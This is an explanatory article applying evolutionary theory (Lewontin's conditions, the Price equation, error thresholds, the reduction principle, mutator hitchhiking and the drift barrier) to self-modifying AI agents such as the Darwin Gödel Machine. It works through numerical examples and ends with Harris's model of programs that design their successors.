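# Natural selection among agents that modify themselves

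## What natural selection requires and what self-modification changes

Natural selection is the process by which some kinds of individual become more common than others because of traits they pass on. Charles Darwin developed the idea for plants and animals, whose hereditary material changes by accident. A self-modifying agent is a system, usually a computer program, that can change its own code, rules or goals, or design the agent that replaces it, so it does not need to wait for a lucky accident. It can still get its changes wrong, and some of the resulting agents will persist while others disappear, so selection can still act on them. How much selection affects them is a question that involves evolutionary biology, decision theory and computer science.

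Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a program of this kind. It starts as a single coding agent, consisting of a large language model and the code that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent can change this code, but the language model stays fixed. It reads the logs of its own performance on a set of programming tasks, proposes one new feature, and writes it into its own code to produce a new agent. If the new agent does not compile, or can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise it joins an archive of agents that remain available as parents. Agents are more likely to become parents if they have high scores and less likely if they already have many working children, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance. The experiments ran this cycle 80 times. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, covers later systems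 in the same line of work, such as Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it is running.

The new agent is a *successor* of the old one. A *lineage* consists of an agent, its successors, their successors, and so on.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the usual statement of what selection requires in *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in what they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will evolve.

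Each of these conditions is easy to find in the archive. The agents carry different code and behave differently. Those with better scores leave more successors. *Fitness* here means the average number of successors an agent leaves, or the share of resources its successors receive. A successor starts from its parent's code with one feature added, so it tends to do well where its parent did. Heredity is the condition that a self-modifying agent can most easily break, since the feature it adds may stop the rest of the code from working.

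Natural selection does not require genes. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether the resemblance between parents and offspring came from genes, other parts of the cell or culture. Selection also occurs without competition for scarce resources, as when two strains of bacteria divide at different speeds in unlimited broth. He also cited experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group in which an enzyme copied bare RNA molecules in a test tube. In the presence of a chemical that slows copying, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, the mutant had no advantage because both doubled every minute.

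Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, found the 1970 wording too strict because it requires fitness itself to be heritable. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if all its members are equally fertile. Godfrey-Smith also considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant. This matters here because human designers fixed the rule that determines which agents in the archive become parents, and the agents cannot alter it, much as pigeons cannot change how a breeder selects them.

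### The Price equation

From Lewontin's conditions one cannot read off how far a population will change, or even in which direction. For that there is an equation that George Price, an American working in London, published in 1970. In words, the change in the average of a trait from one generation to the next is the sum of two terms. The selection term measures how far agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The transmission term measures how far successors differ from their own parents, where each parent counts in proportion to the successors it leaves. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly shortened:

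ΔE(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an agent's value for the trait, E is the average over the parents, and Δz is the difference in z between an agent's successors and the agent. Relative fitness, w, is the agent's number of successors divided by the average number. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w times z, minus the product of their averages. It is positive when agents with higher z tend to have higher w.

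In a population of three agents that solve 1, 4 and 7 tasks out of ten, the average is 4. They leave 0, 1 and 2 successors respectively, an average of 1, so w is also 0, 1 and 2. The average of w times z is (0 + 4 + 14)/3 = 6, and subtracting 1 × 4 gives a selection term of +2. If every successor is an exact copy, the new generation solves 4, 7 and 7 tasks, an average of 6, and selection accounts for the whole rise. If instead faulty copying makes each successor solve one task fewer than its parent, the transmission term is (0 − 1 − 2)/3 = −1, and the average reaches only 5.

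| Successor compared with its parent | Tasks the successors solve | New average | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 4, 7, 7 | 6 | +2 | 0 |
| One task fewer | 3, 6, 6 | 5 | +2 | −1 |
| Three tasks fewer | 1, 4, 4 | 3 | +2 | −3 |
| One task more | 5, 8, 8 | 7 | +2 | +1 |
| No resemblance; every successor solves 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | +2 | −2 |

If each copy loses three tasks, the population gets worse even though the best agent left the most successors. The population neither improves nor declines when copying destroys exactly as much as selection gains. In *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, Frank (2011) treats this balance as the general form of the conflict between the two forces. Above a certain error rate, called the error threshold, selection can no longer keep a favourable design in the population.

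*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) treats fitness itself as the trait, so the selection term becomes the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. Because a variance is never negative, average fitness cannot fall if copying is exact. This is a version of the "fundamental theorem" that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Average fitness can fall when copying is inexact. In organisms, most mutations that affect fitness lower it, so the transmission term reduces average fitness.

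The equation is an identity that follows from the definitions and predicts nothing. The critic Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compare it to the footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that information. The criticism still matters in practice, because the equation covers only one generation, and following a lineage further requires knowing how its agents will design the next.

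### Blind and directed variation

In genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations arise regardless of their effect on the organism. When a trait shifts steadily over many generations, a biologist can be fairly confident that selection caused the shift. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows that the same inference can fail where learners alter what they learn. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each of whom learned from five singers in the previous generation, and tracked how unpredictable the songs were. In one run, singers with simple songs attracted more pupils. In another, pupils chose teachers at random but forgot a few surprising notes. In a third, singers with elaborate songs attracted more pupils, but the pupils forgot enough to outweigh this preference. Songs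 grew simpler along almost identical curves in all three runs, although selection caused the trend in the first, was absent from the second and opposed the trend in the third.

The same doubt applies to a series of self-written programs that improves from version to version. Variation is *blind* when the chance that a change occurs does not depend on whether it would help. Blind changes still have causes, and some may be far more frequent than others. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück devised the classic test for blind variation in 1943, using bacteria. Variation is *directed* when changes are more likely to occur where they would help. An agent that reads its failure log and then writes a tool to deal with the failures produces directed variation, even if the tool turns out to be useless. If its changes help on average, the transmission term is positive, as in the fourth row of the table,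 and the population would improve even if every agent left the same number of successors.

Godfrey-Smith holds that selection can act on directed variation but may then explain less. Nettle would keep the word "Darwinian" for cases in which selection contributes prominently to design, and he places Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory, in which organisms change in response to a felt need, in the transmission term. They disagree more about the label than about the facts. The sizes of the selection and transmission terms matter more, because people do not control both equally. In Harris's model, humans set fitness by deciding which programs receive computing resources, but the successor a program writes depends on the program. If most of a lineage's change comes from transmission, a new rule for choosing parents may do little to change its direction.

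Directed changes can also be very large. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, while Harris expects advanced AI systems to design descendants that may have little in common with their parents after one generation. A random change of that size would almost certainly be fatal. By his count, one terabyte of memory can hold about 7 × 10^2,408,239,965,311 different programs, and nearly all of them crash or loop forever. An agent that can predict which very different programs are likely to work can move to one of them in a single step.

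Whether heredity survives the step depends on *fidelity*, which is how closely a successor resembles its parent in the traits that matter. Godfrey-Smith argues that selection needs only a comparative resemblance: parents and offspring must be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. A successor with entirely new code can have perfect fidelity if it solves the same tasks, and one wrong character can destroy fidelity in an otherwise identical program. Frank (2012) points out in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that Price's equation holds even if descendants do not resemble their ancestors at all. Selection then has no lasting effect. In the last row of the table, the best agent leaves the most successors, but they are no more capable than other agents' successors would be, so the transmission term exactly cancels the selection term. Low fidelity is also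 one reason some writers give for denying that business firms evolve.

Resemblance in the population as a whole is not quite enough either. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of six individuals, three of height 1 and three of height 2. Five of them each leave one offspring of their own height. The sixth, a tall one, leaves seven, of whom four are tall and three short. Tall individuals have more offspring, and height runs in families, yet the average stays at 1.5. An agent that produces half the next generation because it excels at its tasks could have the same effect if it is careless about what it builds.

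Agents that write their successors can also pass on what they have learned. A mouse that learns to avoid a trap does not write the lesson into its genes, but a program can write what it learns into the next version's code or pass on its log.

### Error, chance and inherited information

Three things, then, can make a successor differ from its parent, or make one successor fare differently from another.

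The first is *error*, where the change does not do what the agent intended. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a testing tool that suits one setup and confuses the agent in another. Such errors tend to lower the trait, so their contribution to the transmission term is negative.

*Chance* partly determines which changes an agent tries and which agents survive. A language model typically draws its output at random from many possible continuations, which adds variation among an agent's successors without pushing them in any one direction. Survival depends partly on luck in testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, first tests each new agent on only ten tasks. With so few tasks, an agent that solves 40% in the long run will outscore one that solves 50% about one time in four.

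Luck in survival is easy to mistake for selection. If a power cut had wiped out the weakest of the three agents in the example before it could leave a successor, the covariance would still have been +2. Gardner excludes such accidents by defining fitness as an expected value, an average over all possible outcomes. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is not enough, because an outcome may match its expected value by accident. He also requires that differences in the trait be part of the reason some individuals reproduced more. His test is at least feasible for an archive of programs, because one can rerun the same agents with different random draws and see whether the better ones win again.

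*Inherited information* is what a successor receives from its predecessors about which designs or actions worked. It makes directed variation possible and can make the transmission term positive. It can also mislead the successor if the predecessors drew the wrong lesson or conditions have since changed.

Now suppose that an agent could foresee every consequence of every change. It would make no errors and would have no need to try anything out. If all three agents in the example had this gift and wanted the same thing, each would at once write the best program possible, or one just as good. Their successors would not differ in fitness, the selection term would be zero from then on, and all the improvement would have come through transmission. (They do have to want the same thing. Agents with perfect foresight and different goals would still leave different numbers of successors, and selection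 would sort the goals.)

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design after which the Darwin Gödel Machine is partly named, comes close to this ideal. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, because the effect of a change depends on how the language model was trained and on the tasks it will be given, so they use tests instead. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general obstacle for organisms and societies. A system that anticipates its own future uses a model of itself, and no model is entirely correct. The model will sometimes produce errors, and occasionally an error will be a source of novelty.

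## How selection acts on error and on the rate of change

No agent can rule out mistakes in building its successor, so it matters how many mistakes a lineage can survive. The chemist Manfred Eigen published the standard model of this limit in 1971. He developed it for self-copying molecules, but the argument applies to anything that reproduces by copying its parts.

### Eigen's model and the error threshold

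Suppose a favourable design has L parts, and each part independently goes wrong with probability u whenever an agent makes a successor. The successor then inherits the design intact with probability (1 − u)^L. Suppose also that agents with this design leave s times as many successors as other agents, and that all other designs are equally poor. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) traces this last simplification, the "single peak", to Swetina and Schuster.

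If x is the share of the population that has the design, its share in the next generation is

x′ = s(1 − u)^L x / (sx + 1 − x)

The numerator is the number of intact successors, and the denominator is the total number of successors. The formula omits the chance that an error in a faulty agent restores the design. That chance is negligible when errors are blind and the design is long.

The denominator is never below 1, so the share shrinks towards zero unless s(1 − u)^L exceeds 1. If it does, a rare design spreads until its share reaches (s(1 − u)^L − 1)/(s − 1). Taking logarithms of the condition s(1 − u)^L > 1 shows that the size L must stay below about ln(s)/u when u is small. With s = 10 and L = 1,000, u must stay below about 0.0023.

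| Error rate per part (u) | Successors that are intact | Share at which the design settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% | 89% |
| 0.001 | 37% | 30% |
| 0.002 | 14% | 4% |
| 0.0023 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.0025 | 8% | 0 |

A 1,000-part design with a tenfold advantage keeps 30% of the population at an error rate of 0.001 per part, even though almost two thirds of its successors are faulty. The tolerable error rate grows only with the logarithm of the advantage, so raising the advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold merely doubles it. A design with ten times as many parts tolerates only a tenth of the error rate. A 1,000-part design that is just 10% better than its rivals needs an error rate below about 0.0001, so a population that copies inaccurately loses its small improvements first.

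The formula in *On the behavior of the leading eigenvalue of Eigen's evolutionary matrices* (2014) puts the threshold for a tenfold advantage at an error rate of 37% for a design with 5 parts, 21% for 10, 4.5% for 50 and 2.3% for 100. Numerical solutions for the same four lengths in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) show that the transition gets sharper as the design gets longer. Past the threshold, the population's make-up no longer indicates which design is fittest, and evolution effectively stops.

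The agents go on reproducing at the rate of the poorer designs, but the favourable design disappears among them. This can happen only if faulty agents reproduce. If every error were fatal, there would be no poorer designs to take over, and the favourable one would persist as long as each agent left at least one intact successor on average. So when the Darwin Gödel Machine discards programs that do not compile, it removes the less dangerous errors, while those that leave a program running slightly worse are harder to deal with.

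The threshold is sharp because the model assumes that a single error removes the whole advantage. *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013) shows that if each error removes only a little of it, the population may get gradually worse as the error rate rises. The model also assumes an infinite population. *Quasispecies distribution of Eigen model* notes that the threshold may be lower in a finite one, where the last intact copies can disappear by chance.

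Directed variation undermines the calculation in a different way, because the chance of restoring the design may no longer be negligible. Suppose that u is 0.0025, just past the threshold, but that faulty agents read failure logs and repair the fault in one in ten of their successors. The design then settles at about 9% of the population instead of vanishing. Eigen's limit assumes blind variation, so agents that can repair inherited faults may exceed it.

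### Survival of the flattest

In Eigen's single-peak model every error is equally harmful, but real designs differ in how well they tolerate change. A program tuned to one setup may fail after a small alteration, while a simpler one keeps working. Harris uses a standard biological model to show that the simpler program can outcompete the tuned one even if its best version is worse than the tuned program's best.

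In this model a design is a point in a space of d dimensions. Fitness is highest at one point and falls off around it in the shape of a bell curve. Each successor lands at a random distance from its parent, in no preferred direction. The long-run growth factor of the population around the peak is

λ = f_max × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

where f_max is the height of the peak and ν is the variance of the changes divided by the square of the peak's width. When ν is 1, a typical change is as large as the peak is wide, and when ν is 0.01, it is a tenth as large.

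The formula comes from a balance between selection and new changes. Selection narrows the population's spread around the peak, because agents far from it leave few successors, and new changes widen the spread again. With a peak of width 1 and ν = 1, the spread settles at a variance of about 1.618 in each dimension. Selection reduces this to 0.618, and the next round of changes adds 1. More successors land where fitness is low when the spread is wider relative to the peak.

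In two dimensions, a narrow peak of height 3 with ν = 1 gives a growth factor of about 1.15, while a broad peak of height 2 with ν = 0.01 gives about 1.81, so the population on the lower peak takes over. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". If the variance of all changes fell to a fifth, the narrow peak would be slightly ahead, at 1.93 to 1.91. More dimensions favour the broad peak, because a change can go wrong in more ways. In ten dimensions, with the original values of ν, the narrow peak gives 0.02 and the broad one 1.21.

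Harris cites virus experiments by Rafael Sanjuán and his colleagues as confirmation, and researchers have also tested the idea on digital organisms in a program called Avida. The formula does not carry over to self-designing programs because it requires symmetric mutation, in which a change from one design to another is as likely as the reverse. Harris rejects that assumption for AI systems, which move one way through the space of designs, and expects no steady state there. The reason the broad peak wins still applies, however: an agent's success over many generations depends on how its successors fare as well as on its own fitness.

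### The reduction principle

The errors discussed so far occur at a fixed rate, but the modification rate, meaning how often or how much a lineage changes itself per generation, can vary between lineages and pass from parent to successor. Biologists study how such rates evolve using *modifiers*, which are genes that alter something such as the mutation rate without directly affecting survival or fertility. Selection acts on a modifier indirectly, because the modifier spreads or disappears along with the designs it helps to produce.

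In a population near equilibrium in a constant environment, selection favors modifiers that reduce change. This is the reduction principle, which Marcus Feldman first found in 1972 for recombination, the shuffling of genes between parents. Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman (2017), in *Unified reduction principle for the evolution of mutation, migration, and recombination*, proved it for all three processes in one framework.

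The Price equation suggests why selection at equilibrium should favor lineages that change less. The selection term is positive as long as fitness varies, and at equilibrium the transmission term cancels it. Changes therefore lower fitness on average, so a lineage that changes less loses less fitness.

The proof rests on a theorem by Samuel Karlin, which says that when members of a population switch between states with different growth rates, more switching makes the population as a whole grow more slowly. Suppose one design leaves two successors per generation, another leaves one, and a fixed fraction of successors switches to the design its parent did not have. The long-run growth factor per generation is 1.98 if that fraction is 1%, 1.82 if it is 10% and 1.5 if it is half. If two lineages start at the same size, after fifty generations the one that switches 1% of the time outnumbers the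 one that switches 10% of the time by about 65 to 1.

Altenberg (2013), in *Implications of the Reduction Principle for Cosmological Natural Selection*, applies the theorem to the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that black holes produce new universes whose physical constants differ slightly from those of the parent. If universes also differ in how faithfully they pass on their constants, the most faithful kind comes to dominate. Altenberg concludes that selection favours both fitness and faithful inheritance, and that there may be a trade-off between them. A feature that seems to lower fitness may exist because it helps the design reproduce accurately. In a program, this could be a slow check of each successor that takes time away from other tasks.

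Karlin's theorem does not require changes to be blind. Suppose that in the two-design example every change to the poorer design turns it into the better one, while a change to the better design turns it into the poorer one only one time in ten. A lineage that has the better design and never changes grows by a factor of 2 per step, while one that changes at every step grows by a factor of 1.90. So even changes that nearly always help are a disadvantage once the best design is common.

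Before that point they are an advantage. A lineage that has only the poorer design and never changes grows by a factor of 1, so it would do much better at 1.90. The reduction principle does not apply here, because it concerns populations that have already settled into a balance among a fixed set of designs. If agents keep inventing new designs, as Harris expects, the population may never reach such a balance.

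The proof's second condition, which self-modifying agents may not meet, is that the modifier scales all changes equally. *The Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Linear Variation in Genetic Transmission* (2008) states that such a modifier can invade if and only if it makes the changes rarer. *The Evolution of Dispersal in Random Environments and The Principle of Partial Control* (2011) explains that equal scaling is natural when a single kind of event causes all the changes and the modifier controls how often that event occurs. An agent that rewrites its code can also choose how large a rewrite to make, and small and large rewrites lead to different designs. Altenberg describes the analysis of changes that vary in size as "very much an open problem".

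### Changing environments

In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why mutation had not disappeared, as it should have if less change were always better, and wrote that "no answer seems possible at present". *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* recalls his question and lists two forces that oppose lower mutation rates: some mutations are beneficial, and accurate copying takes energy and time.

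Mutations are most likely to be beneficial when the environment keeps changing. Suppose the environment alternates between two states every T generations, and each state suits one design and kills the other. A lineage that copies itself perfectly dies out at the first change. If a fraction m of successors switches design in every generation, some will have the right design when the environment changes. In each of the other T − 1 generations, the same fraction dies. The lineage's growth over T generations is therefore proportional to m(1 − m)^(T − 1), which is greatest when m = 1/T.

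When the environment changes every ten generations, the best modification rate is 10%. Over those ten generations, a lineage that switches at this rate multiplies about four times as much as one that switches 1% of the time, and about forty times as much as one that switches half the time. Egbert Leigh analysed mutation rates in alternating environments in the early 1970s, and in 1989 Kazushige Ishii and his colleagues derived the rate 1/T for strong selection, where T is the number of generations between changes. *Evolution in changing environments* extends the models to environments that change at random or favour one design more strongly than the other.

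The speed of environmental change matters for other kinds of variability too. *An equilibrium for phenotypic variance in fluctuating environments owing to epigenetics* describes simulations of a gene that makes its carriers more variable without changing their mutation rate. When the environment changed rapidly, the more variable form stayed around half the population. When each cycle lasted more than 50 generations, it fell to about a fifth. In a slow cycle, the population has time to get close to the best design, and departures from that design are harmful for most of the cycle.

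The rate 1/T applies when successors switch without knowing whether the environment has changed. An agent that can detect a change could switch only then and avoid the losses from switching at other times, provided it can trust its observation.

### Hitchhiking and population size

Even in a constant environment, a population may not be at equilibrium. While it is still far from the best available design, a gene that raises the mutation rate, called a *mutator*, can spread by hitchhiking. The mutator causes many harmful mutations and an occasional beneficial one. In an asexual population, where each individual inherits everything from a single parent, a beneficial mutation stays attached to the mutator that produced it. If carriers of the mutation take over the population, the mutator takes over with them. Mutators have repeatedly spread this way in laboratory cultures of bacteria.

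The Darwin Gödel Machine is asexual in this sense, because each agent comes from one parent's code. A careless habit of rewriting could spread through its archive if the habit once produced a very good agent whose successors kept it. Programs that borrowed code from several parents could inherit the improvement without the habit.

*Sign of selection on mutation rate modifiers depends on population size* (Raynes, Wylie and colleagues, 2018) reports that hitchhiking works only in populations above a certain size. The paper starts from a single mutator in a population of N individuals. A gene with no effect would have a 1/N chance of eventually taking over by luck. The mutator's chance of hitchhiking is roughly the ratio of beneficial to harmful mutations, multiplied by the chance that a beneficial mutation spreads once it has appeared. This product hardly depends on N, so it exceeds 1/N in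 a large population, where selection favours the mutator, and is less than 1/N in a small one. In a small population, the mutator also rarely takes over by luck, because its harmful mutations put it at a disadvantage.

In the paper's main example, harmful mutations are 100 times as frequent as beneficial ones, and a beneficial mutation raises fitness by 10%. Such a mutation spreads about 18% of the time, so the critical population size is 100/0.18, or roughly 550.

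Raynes and his colleagues tested the prediction in yeast. They deleted a DNA repair gene, which raised the mutation rate about twentyfold, and grew these mutators with normal cells, starting with about equal numbers of each. At regular intervals they diluted the cultures to a fixed number of cells and let them grow back. Each competition lasted 225 to 250 generations.

| Cells left after each dilution | Competitions | Mutators won | Mutators lost | Undecided |
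|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 276 | 162 | 25 | 89 |
| About 80 | 275 | 112 | 124 | 39 |
| About 20 | 273 | 53 | 208 | 12 |

The winners' fitness fits the proposed mechanism, in which mutators spread by hitchhiking on beneficial mutations. In the large populations, every winning mutator population the team measured was fitter than its ancestors. In the small ones, some were no fitter or were less fit, which suggests they had won by luck. Normal cells that won in small populations had mostly gained little or no fitness and had won by outlasting the mutators.

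*Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent* (Raynes and Weinreich, 2019) reports simulations in which each mutator's chance of taking over the population was the same however many there were at the start. A larger group was more likely to succeed only because it had more members. Biologists had often suggested otherwise, arguing that mutators also need to be common at the start so that they find a beneficial mutation before the normal cells do.

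An archive of eighty programs is well below the critical size of 550, so selection would favour cautious agents if rewrites were as rarely beneficial as mutations. But if one change in five were beneficial instead of about one in a hundred, with the same 18% chance of spreading, the critical size would be about 28. Agents that direct their changes well could therefore gain from frequent modification even in a small archive. This is only a rough estimate, because the original formula assumes that beneficial changes are rare.

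### The drift barrier

When harmful changes dominate, selection lowers the error rate, but not to zero. Michael Lynch's *drift-barrier hypothesis* explains where the decline stops. As errors become rarer, a lineage gains less by removing more of them, until *genetic drift*, the random variation in how many offspring individuals leave, outweighs the gain.

In an asexual population, a modifier that prevents harmful errors gains an advantage about equal to the reduction in their rate. If 2% of successors suffer a harmful error, halving that rate raises fitness by about 1%, and selection in a population of 10,000 will easily favour the modifier. If 0.02% of successors do, halving the rate raises fitness by only 0.01%, or one part in 10,000, which is about the threshold below which drift outweighs selection in a population of this size. In a population of 100, this threshold would be a hundred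 times higher.

The hypothesis predicts higher mutation rates in populations with a smaller *effective* size, which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that the mutation rate per DNA letter is roughly inversely proportional to effective population size, across species whose effective sizes differ a thousandfold. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) found an inverse relation across 14 species for another kind of mutation, the gain or loss of short pieces of DNA.

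If so, species would also have higher mutation rates than their biochemistry requires. An experiment in *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* supports this. Microbial populations that had permanently lost an important DNA repair system quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means, so there was room for improvement elsewhere.

Population size cannot be the whole explanation. There are far fewer humans than bacteria, yet *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* points out that humans have one of the lowest mutation rates per cell division, though one of the highest per generation. One possible reason is that large genomes need more accurate copying to avoid a harmful mutation in every generation. *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* adds that long-lived species seem best at keeping mutations out of their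 egg and sperm cells despite their small populations, and argues that long life strengthens selection for accuracy. Biologists still disagree about how close selection brings mutation rates to an optimum.

The drift barrier limits how accurate selection can make copying when improvements have to arise by accident. An agent that designs its successor can add a check against errors far too rare for selection to act on. But because those errors are so rare, selection would also do little to preserve the check. If a later agent removed it to save time, its lineage would be slightly worse off, but in a small population this would hardly affect the lineage's chances of survival.

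## Models of agents that design their successors

The models in the previous section describe small changes among a fixed set of designs. Harris adapted them to programs that write entirely new successors. Selection works as before, but Harris replaced random mutation with probabilities that depend on how each program designs its successors.

### A tree of programs

In this model, every possible program is a point on an infinite tree, and branches lead from each program to the successors it might write. Harris assumes that a lineage never returns to an earlier program, because there are so many possible programs that it has practically no chance of doing so. An exact copy of a program counts as a new point.

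When program m writes a successor, Q_nm is the probability that the successor is program n. These probabilities depend only on m's code and the computer that runs it. People control only m's fitness, f_m, which is the computing power they give to its successors. They might base it on how well m does some other job, or on their own judgement after talking to m or testing what it writes. Q covers only runs in which a program finishes a successor within the time limit, so a program that often crashes has a lower fitness.

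Each generation has two steps: multiply the amount of each program by its fitness, then divide the result among its possible successors according to Q. Suppose a program with fitness 2 writes program X three times out of four and program Y otherwise. One unit of it turns into 1.5 units of X and 0.5 units of Y. If y(t) lists the amounts of all programs in generation t, and F is a matrix with the fitnesses on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then

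y(t + 1) = QF y(t)

The total amount grows each generation by a factor equal to the population's average fitness. It can grow without limit even though computers are scarce, because only the shares matter. Doubling every program's fitness would not change the shares.

### The lineage exponent

The *lineage exponent* of a program is the long-run growth factor per generation of everything descended from it. If one unit of the program has Z(s) units of descendants after s generations, the exponent is

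g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

Z(s) is the product of the lineage's average fitness in each generation so far. The exponent is therefore the geometric mean, across generations, of the programs' arithmetic mean fitness in each generation.

Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B and all its descendants have fitness 2. If both start with one unit, A's line has 3 units after one generation and B's has 2. A's line then stays at 3, while B's doubles each generation, reaching 4 after two generations and 1,024 after ten. The nth root of 3 approaches 1 as n grows (it is about 1.12 for n = 10 and 1.01 for n = 100), so A's exponent is 1, while B's is 2. A's own fitness doesn't affect its exponent, because a single generation contributes nothing to a long-run average.

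Survival of the flattest has the same explanation, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine, applies the idea by choosing parents according to how well their descendants are likely to do. The same idea explains how selection can improve the way programs are modified. Abramsky and colleagues describe a form of genetic programming, a method that breeds programs by altering and recombining code, in which the operators that alter the code can also change. Although nobody can generally predict what a self-modification will do, the system can measure the fitness of the programs that result, and an operator that tends to produce better programs then spreads with them.

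The exponent cannot rise along a line of descent, because everything descended from a successor is also descended from its parent. For example, suppose a mediocre program has fitness 1. One time in a hundred it writes a program whose whole line has fitness 2, and otherwise it writes programs whose lines have fitness 1 forever. It has about 6 units of descendants after ten generations and 5,244 after twenty, nearly all of them from the rare branch. Starting with 1% of the successors makes that branch smaller by a constant factor, but the s-th root of a constant factor approaches 1 as the number of generations, s, grows. The mediocre program therefore has an exponent of 2, the same as its best successor.

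A program whose exponent is below that of the lineage's founder may have many descendants for a while, but their share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing. In one of Harris's examples, the founder has fitness 1 and every program is equally likely to write a better or a worse successor. The first change raises or lowers fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, the next by 1/8, and so on. The founder's exponent is 2. If the first change lowers fitness to 1/2, even unbroken improvement afterwards can only bring it back towards 1. A line has one chance in 1,024 of improving at each of its first ten steps, but in the long run every surviving program descends from a line that did.

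An exponent equal to the founder's does not guarantee survival. If one lineage has a constant fitness of 1 and another has fitness 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, both have an exponent of 1, but the second lineage's share still falls to zero. Some lineages have no exponent because their fitness alternates between high and low over increasingly long periods, so the average never settles. Harris handles these with upper and lower exponents, which are the limits between which the average fluctuates.

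The model leaves out chance because it tracks amounts that can be divided indefinitely. A successor with a probability of 1% always receives exactly 1%, but in an archive of eighty agents, that successor might never appear.

Nothing in the model so far guarantees that average fitness will rise. If every program writes a successor half as fit as itself, average fitness falls towards zero, and selection cannot prevent this because there are no better programs to select. Average fitness can also fall when some programs are better than others. In the example of A and B, it starts at 2.5, drops to 1.4 after one generation, and then climbs towards 2. It never returns to 2.5 because A, the fittest program at the start, never writes another A.

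### Locked copies

Harris shows that fitness converges to the best reachable value if every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of leaving a *locked* copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original, and its only successors are further locked copies.

Suppose η is 10%, so a tenth of A's successors are locked copies with fitness 3. The other nine tenths still have fitness 1.

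| Generation | B's line | A's line, no locked copies | Average fitness | A's line, with locked copies | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.40 | 3 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.57 | 3.6 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 32 | 3 | 1.91 | 27 | 2.37 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3 | 2.00 | 5,908 | 2.85 |

Average fitness still falls at first, but the locked copies triple in every generation and overtake B's line in the sixth.

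Ordinary copies, which design successors just as A does, would not be enough. If a tenth of A's successors were such copies, only a tenth of their successors would be copies in turn. The number of copies would be multiplied by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 each generation, and B's line would win. A would have to copy itself more than two thirds of the time to beat B. For the weaker condition that every program has a probability of at least η of leaving a successor no worse than itself, Harris proves only that the long-run growth factor is at least η times the best reachable fitness. Under this condition, average fitness may oscillate forever.

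The proof for locked copies compares the growth rates of two groups. The first contains all locked copies with fitness above a threshold set slightly below the best reachable fitness, and the second contains all other programs. If the best reachable fitness is 3 and η is 10%, for example, the threshold could be 2.8. Some reachable program has fitness above 2.8, and its locked copies multiply by that fitness every generation, so the first group eventually grows by a factor of more than 2.8 per generation.

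The second group cannot grow that fast. Its members with fitness of 2.8 or less multiply by at most 2.8. It may also contain unlocked programs with fitness between 2.8 and 3, but at least a tenth of their successors are locked copies, which belong to the first group. Each of these programs therefore adds at most 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 successors to the second group. The first group's share of the population approaches 100%, which brings average fitness to at least 2.8. Since the argument works for any threshold between 2.7 and 3, average fitness must converge to 3.

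Locked copies, which no longer modify themselves, therefore take over the population. Fitness converges because they end up with nearly all the computing power, much as the reduction principle favours lineages that change less. A shrinking share of the population continues to explore, and if it finds a better program, locked copies of that program displace the old ones.

The condition is demanding because it applies to every program in the tree, and in the model people do not control what programs write. Operators could enforce it from outside by storing each program and running exact copies of it. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's does only part of this, because it keeps old agents but uses them as parents of modified agents. The theorem also requires a locked copy to keep its fitness forever, but a copy that was once the best may become useless if the tasks change.

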